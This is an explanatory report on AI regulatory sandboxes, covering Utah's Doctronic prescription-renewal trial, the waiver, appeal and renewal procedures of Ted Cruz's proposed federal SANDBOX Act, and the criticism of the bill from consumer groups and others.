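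Other states may face similar disputes. Arizona, Delaware and Texas have AI sandboxes, and Wyoming was preparing one in January 2026. The law firm Hooper Lundy warned that authority over clinical AI remains unsettled in such states.

### Are patients test subjects?

Critics of sandboxes object that the public bears the risk of an experiment run for a company's benefit. Doctronic's patients at least know they are taking part, because the company must tell them they are dealing with AI and obtain their consent. It must also let them ask for a physician at any point. The added risk is modest during the first phase because a physician approves each renewal.

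But consent means less when there is little evidence to base it on. Before the launch, Doctronic relied on a study, co-written by its founders, of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, whereas Doctronic's patients in Utah have long-term conditions and existing prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Stanford Law School, 2026) summarises a March 2026 commentary in which Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, criticised the limited evidence. Mello also noted that no independent evaluation was planned at the time. The Office has since started one and named Mello to its advisory group on health AI.

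Compensation was another weak point. The contract preserved patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, four months after the launch, the Office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals. The Office now bars participants from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry insurance or set aside their own funds to cover it.

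Supporters reply that patients also face risks without the trial. The Office cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. It also notes that Utah's pharmacists may already give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without a prescriber's approval. These are reasonable grounds for testing a faster way to renew prescriptions. However, the death figure covers every reason for missing medicine, including cost, and faster renewal helps only patients who would otherwise run out.

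After three months, the Office also lacked robust evidence of benefits. It had planned to measure most benefits in the later phases, when physicians will provide much less protection to patients relying on the software.

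## What would the SANDBOX Act change in US federal rules?

The SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply to have federal agencies' rules waived or modified for up to ten years. The White House could grant a waiver even after the responsible agency had refused it. A waiver could not exempt a company from laws that Congress passed or from state law. Congress has not passed the bill.

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act as S. 2750 on 10 September 2025. Seven weeks earlier, the White House had released its AI Action Plan, which recommended regulatory sandboxes. Cruz argues that outdated federal rules hold American developers back in a race with China. The committee's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, also cites Britain's fintech sandbox and Utah's schemes as forerunners.

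The U.S. Congress' *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would let companies seek relief from nearly any federal rule, and from the guidance and FAQs that agencies publish alongside their rules. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run the scheme. The EU's AI sandboxes offer much narrower relief, mainly protection from fines.

### A refused applicant's route

Suppose a bank wants to test an AI model that decides who gets a loan, but a federal rule stands in the way. The bank's application for relief under the SANDBOX Act must identify the rule, explain why the bank needs relief, and describe the foreseeable risks and how the bank would reduce them. It must also describe a benefit, which can be a gain in the bank's own efficiency rather than a benefit to consumers.

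OSTP's Director sends the application to the agency that enforces the rule. The agency weighs the benefits against the risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. It must consult the private sector and technical experts, but the bill does not require it to hear from consumers. If the agency refuses, it must explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that harm is, and why a partial waiver would not work. It can also recommend changes. The bank then has 60 days to revise the application, and the agency has up to 60 more to reconsider.

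If the bank appeals instead, the Director decides whether it has answered the agency's concerns, and can approve the waiver.

| Step | Time allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Director sends the application to the agency | 14 days | 14 days |
| Agency reviews the application and refuses | 90 days | 104 days |
| Director decides the appeal in the bank's favour | 60 days | 164 days |
| Director supplies a written agreement | 45 days | 209 days |

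These steps take up to 209 days. The agency can request one 30-day extension, for a total of 239 days. The actual wait would be longer, because the bill sets no deadline for filing the appeal and the waiver takes effect only once the bank enters into the agreement.

If an agency did not respond to a waiver application within 90 days, the Director would presume that it had no objection and could "proceed with the application". The applicant would still need a written agreement with both the Director and the head of the agency, so some coverage of the bill was wrong to describe waivers as automatic. For example, a news report reproduced in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Senator ted cruz ai sandbox bill* said that the applicant would get its waiver if the agency missed the deadline. An agency short of staff could, however, lose its chance to object by missing it. The bill does not say what happens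 if the Director overrules an agency head's refusal and the agency head then declines to sign the agreement.

### Ten years of relief

A waiver would last two years, and the company could request up to four two-year renewals. The Director would have to grant a renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and failed to correct the problem. The company would not have to show that it needs more time or that the agency has learned anything from the trial.

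Dozens of public interest groups opposed the bill in a letter dated 9 December 2025 (Center for Progressive Reform, *Joint Letter to Congress Opposing the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750)*). In the copy published by the writers' union WGA, they call a decade "far more time than could ever be necessary" for a pilot. Shorter limits elsewhere support their objection, since Utah's trials can last at most three years and fintech sandboxes usually allow one.

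During the trial, the company must tell the Director and the agency within 72 hours about any incident that harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage, or involves an unfair or deceptive practice. It must also disclose publicly that it is taking part, what risks consumers may face and where they can complain. A notice on its website would be enough. The bill does not require consumers' consent or cap the number of customers, although it describes the trials as taking place "on a limited basis".

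Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects that companies could get "hall passes" from safety rules and that the bill treats Americans as test subjects. The National Consumer Law Center describes the relief as "waivers of federal law up to a decade". A waiver could last a decade if a company gets every renewal, but "federal law" is too broad because statutes stay in force. Consumers also keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or seek a court order, though a claim could be harder to win if it depended on a rule that the Director and the agency had waived.

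Public Citizen's concern is most justified when a trial goes wrong. Under the bill, the Director can revoke a waiver only if the company has broken its agreement and has had 30 days to fix the breach. The agency could penalise the company during those 30 days, because protection from enforcement depends on compliance. But if the agreement did not require the company to stop after serious harm, it could comply fully and still continue with a product that had proved dangerous. Utah, by contrast, can end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

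### The White House as applicant and judge

The Director could also apply for a waiver of any eligible rule that the Director believes holds back AI in the United States. The agency would review this application like any other. If the agency refused, the Director would write a statement answering its objections and then decide whether the statement was good enough. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) points out that OSTP would be ruling on its own appeal.

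If the Director's application succeeded, any company could apply to use the same waiver, provided it signed an agreement. If most banks used the waiver, it would in effect suspend the rule for the whole industry rather than for a small trial.

Michael Kratsios, the Director at the time, gave a different impression at a Senate hearing on the day Cruz introduced the bill. According to the transcript in *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies* (Hendrix, 2025), Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether someone would be waving a wand every day, "saying no and yes". Kratsios replied, "No, no, that sits with the agencies." He was talking about sandboxes in general. Under Cruz's bill, the agencies would decide first, but the Director could overrule a refusal.

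Critics on both the left and the right say this power could lead to favouritism. Goodwin, in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, warns that OSTP could hand out exemptions to individual businesses as "political favors", with little transparency or oversight. American Thinker's *Who gets to play in the AI sandbox?* (2025), a conservative opinion piece, objects to giving "unilateral" power to a Director with longstanding ties to the technology industry and would prefer states to run their own sandboxes. The Director, Kratsios, was managing director of Scale AI, a data company, before returning to government.

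"Unilateral" overstates the Director's power, since an agency must first refuse or fail to answer. The bill also provides more transparency than Goodwin suggests. The Director must invite public comment on the process and criteria for assessing risk. The Director must then send Congress an annual report that names every participant and includes the application materials. But Congress would often receive this information only after the trial had begun, and companies would not have to disclose trade secrets publicly.

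The bill does less to prevent favouritism in the decision itself. The Director decides an appeal by judging whether the company has dealt with the agency's concerns. The bill adds no conflict-of-interest rule, though general federal ethics law would apply. Unlike the EU's scheme, it gives small companies no priority. Meta welcomed the proposal in *WTAS*, the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, saying it could help a wide range of businesses and "not just a select few".

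### Could a bank stop explaining loan refusals?

In September 2025, OSTP (2025) asked the public which federal rules hinder AI. In a response from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Richards (2025) argues that lenders' duty to tell people why they were refused credit limits the use of complex models whose results are hard to interpret. Richards wants an "explainability safe harbor" that would let lenders use such models with internal controls while still meeting the law's transparency requirements. Kraus lists the duty among the rules that companies may try to escape through the sandbox.

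But the core of the duty comes from a statute. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles anyone refused credit to a statement of reasons (govinfo), which must contain "the specific reasons" (OpenJurist). The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires notices when a lender refuses credit, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains. The bank could not obtain a waiver from either statute. The law firm Steptoe reads the bill the same way in *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*.

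The bank could seek relief from Regulation B, which implements the first statute. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's interpretation of the rule, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, but the number of reasons is not fixed. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender cannot simply cite its internal standards. But it need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. Current rules therefore already require much less than a full account of how a model works.

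With a waiver of these details, the bank might send a vaguer notice, and the Bureau could not penalise it for breaching the waived parts of the rule. A refused applicant could still sue, arguing that the notice failed to give specific reasons. If the Chamber wants lenders firmly protected from such claims, Congress will probably have to amend the statute.

The example also shows a gap in how agencies would assess risk. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, which would not normally include an unjustified loan refusal. The bill's list of risks also omits discrimination and loss of privacy, so an agency worried about either would have to treat it as an unfair or deceptive practice, or show a danger to health. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) told OSTP that civil rights law "is not a regulatory mismatch" and that weakening these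 protections would harm consumers without speeding up innovation.

Other rules would be easier to waive or modify under the bill. Kraus reports that Business Roundtable, another business group, wants the Federal Reserve to stop applying 2011 guidance on risk management in banks to generative AI, and the bill expressly covers guidance. Rules that assume a human driver could also qualify if they appear only in an agency's regulations. Modifying those rules to replace the old safeguard with one suited to self-driving vehicles would be safer than waiving them.

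### Supervision or deregulation?

Supporters argue that agencies rarely revise old rules on their own. R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. Age alone does not make a rule obsolete, but the figures make it plausible that some rules have outlived their purpose. R Street, a think tank that favours limited regulation, sees the sandbox as a way to identify such rules.

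Kratsios cited the example of a pilot programme from Donald Trump's first term that let companies test drones under special arrangements. He credited it with supplying the data for a later rule on flying drones beyond the operator's sight. Supporters of the SANDBOX Act promise this kind of regulatory learning, but the drone programme began with an executive order and did not need the Act. The Chamber likewise says in its letter that agencies already have powers to grant waivers and exemptions, though they rarely use them for AI.

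The dispute is largely about whether agencies are too cautious. The Abundance Institute, which supports the bill, says that it "flips the burden onto regulators". This is a fair description, because agencies would have to justify refusals in detail, an agency's failure to respond would favor the applicant, and renewals would be the default. Supporters think this would overcome agency inertia, while critics think it would weaken the bodies that know most about why the rules exist.

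Cruz told the hearing that a sandbox is "not a free pass", and the bill does provide for supervision through agreements, incident reports and regular progress reports. But its stated purposes are to encourage AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation, and do not include protecting consumers or learning which rules work.

The procedure for permanent changes favours deregulation even more. Each year, soon after 1 May, the Director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. The Director would have to explain in the same message why Congress should change each rule waived under the scheme. Read literally, the bill also requires this explanation for each rule that an agency refused to waive. It does not require a list of rules that trials had shown to be worth keeping. A separate annual report would have to describe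 any harm to the public.

Congress could then amend or repeal the listed rules through a fast-track resolution. Committees would have ten legislative days to act before losing control of the resolution, and the House would debate it for no more than two hours. The Congressional Review Act already provides a quick way to overturn recent rules, but Cruz's procedure would also apply to older ones. Kraus says that simple majorities would be enough and that senators could not filibuster (block a vote by prolonging debate). The bill's text is less clear on this, because it prevents senators from debating whether to take up the resolution but sets no time limit for debating the resolution itself.

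*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a September 2026 report from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill covers enough rules to justify "broad". The report's full title also calls the deregulation "unfettered", which goes too far because statutes remain in force and only Congress could make a change permanent under the fast-track procedure. Kraus makes the more useful criticism that the bill allows rules to be adapted to AI but does nothing to favour adapting them over removing them.

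The National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) supports AI sandboxes but argues that the United States needs better-designed ones.

### Where the bill stands

S. 2750 went to Cruz's committee the day it was introduced. In May 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2750* still listed that referral as the latest action, and the bill was still a proposal when the Center for American Progress criticised it in September. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

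Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced a broader bill, S. 3998, on 5 March 2026. According to congress.wiki, it would open a federal sandbox to all kinds of products and services, with or without AI. A new office would run the scheme within the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House body that reviews agencies' regulations. Courts could consider only whether agencies had followed the Act, which would make it hard to challenge a waiver as unwise or unsafe.

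Another AI sandbox proposal appeared in the CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about cryptocurrency. Its "AI Innovation Labs" would let companies test AI in financial services under relaxed oversight. On 3 August 2026, a coalition of 78 organisations asked Senate leaders to remove the provisions, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026). The coalition, which did not oppose AI in finance, argued that companies should develop it under existing consumer protection, civil rights and financial rules.
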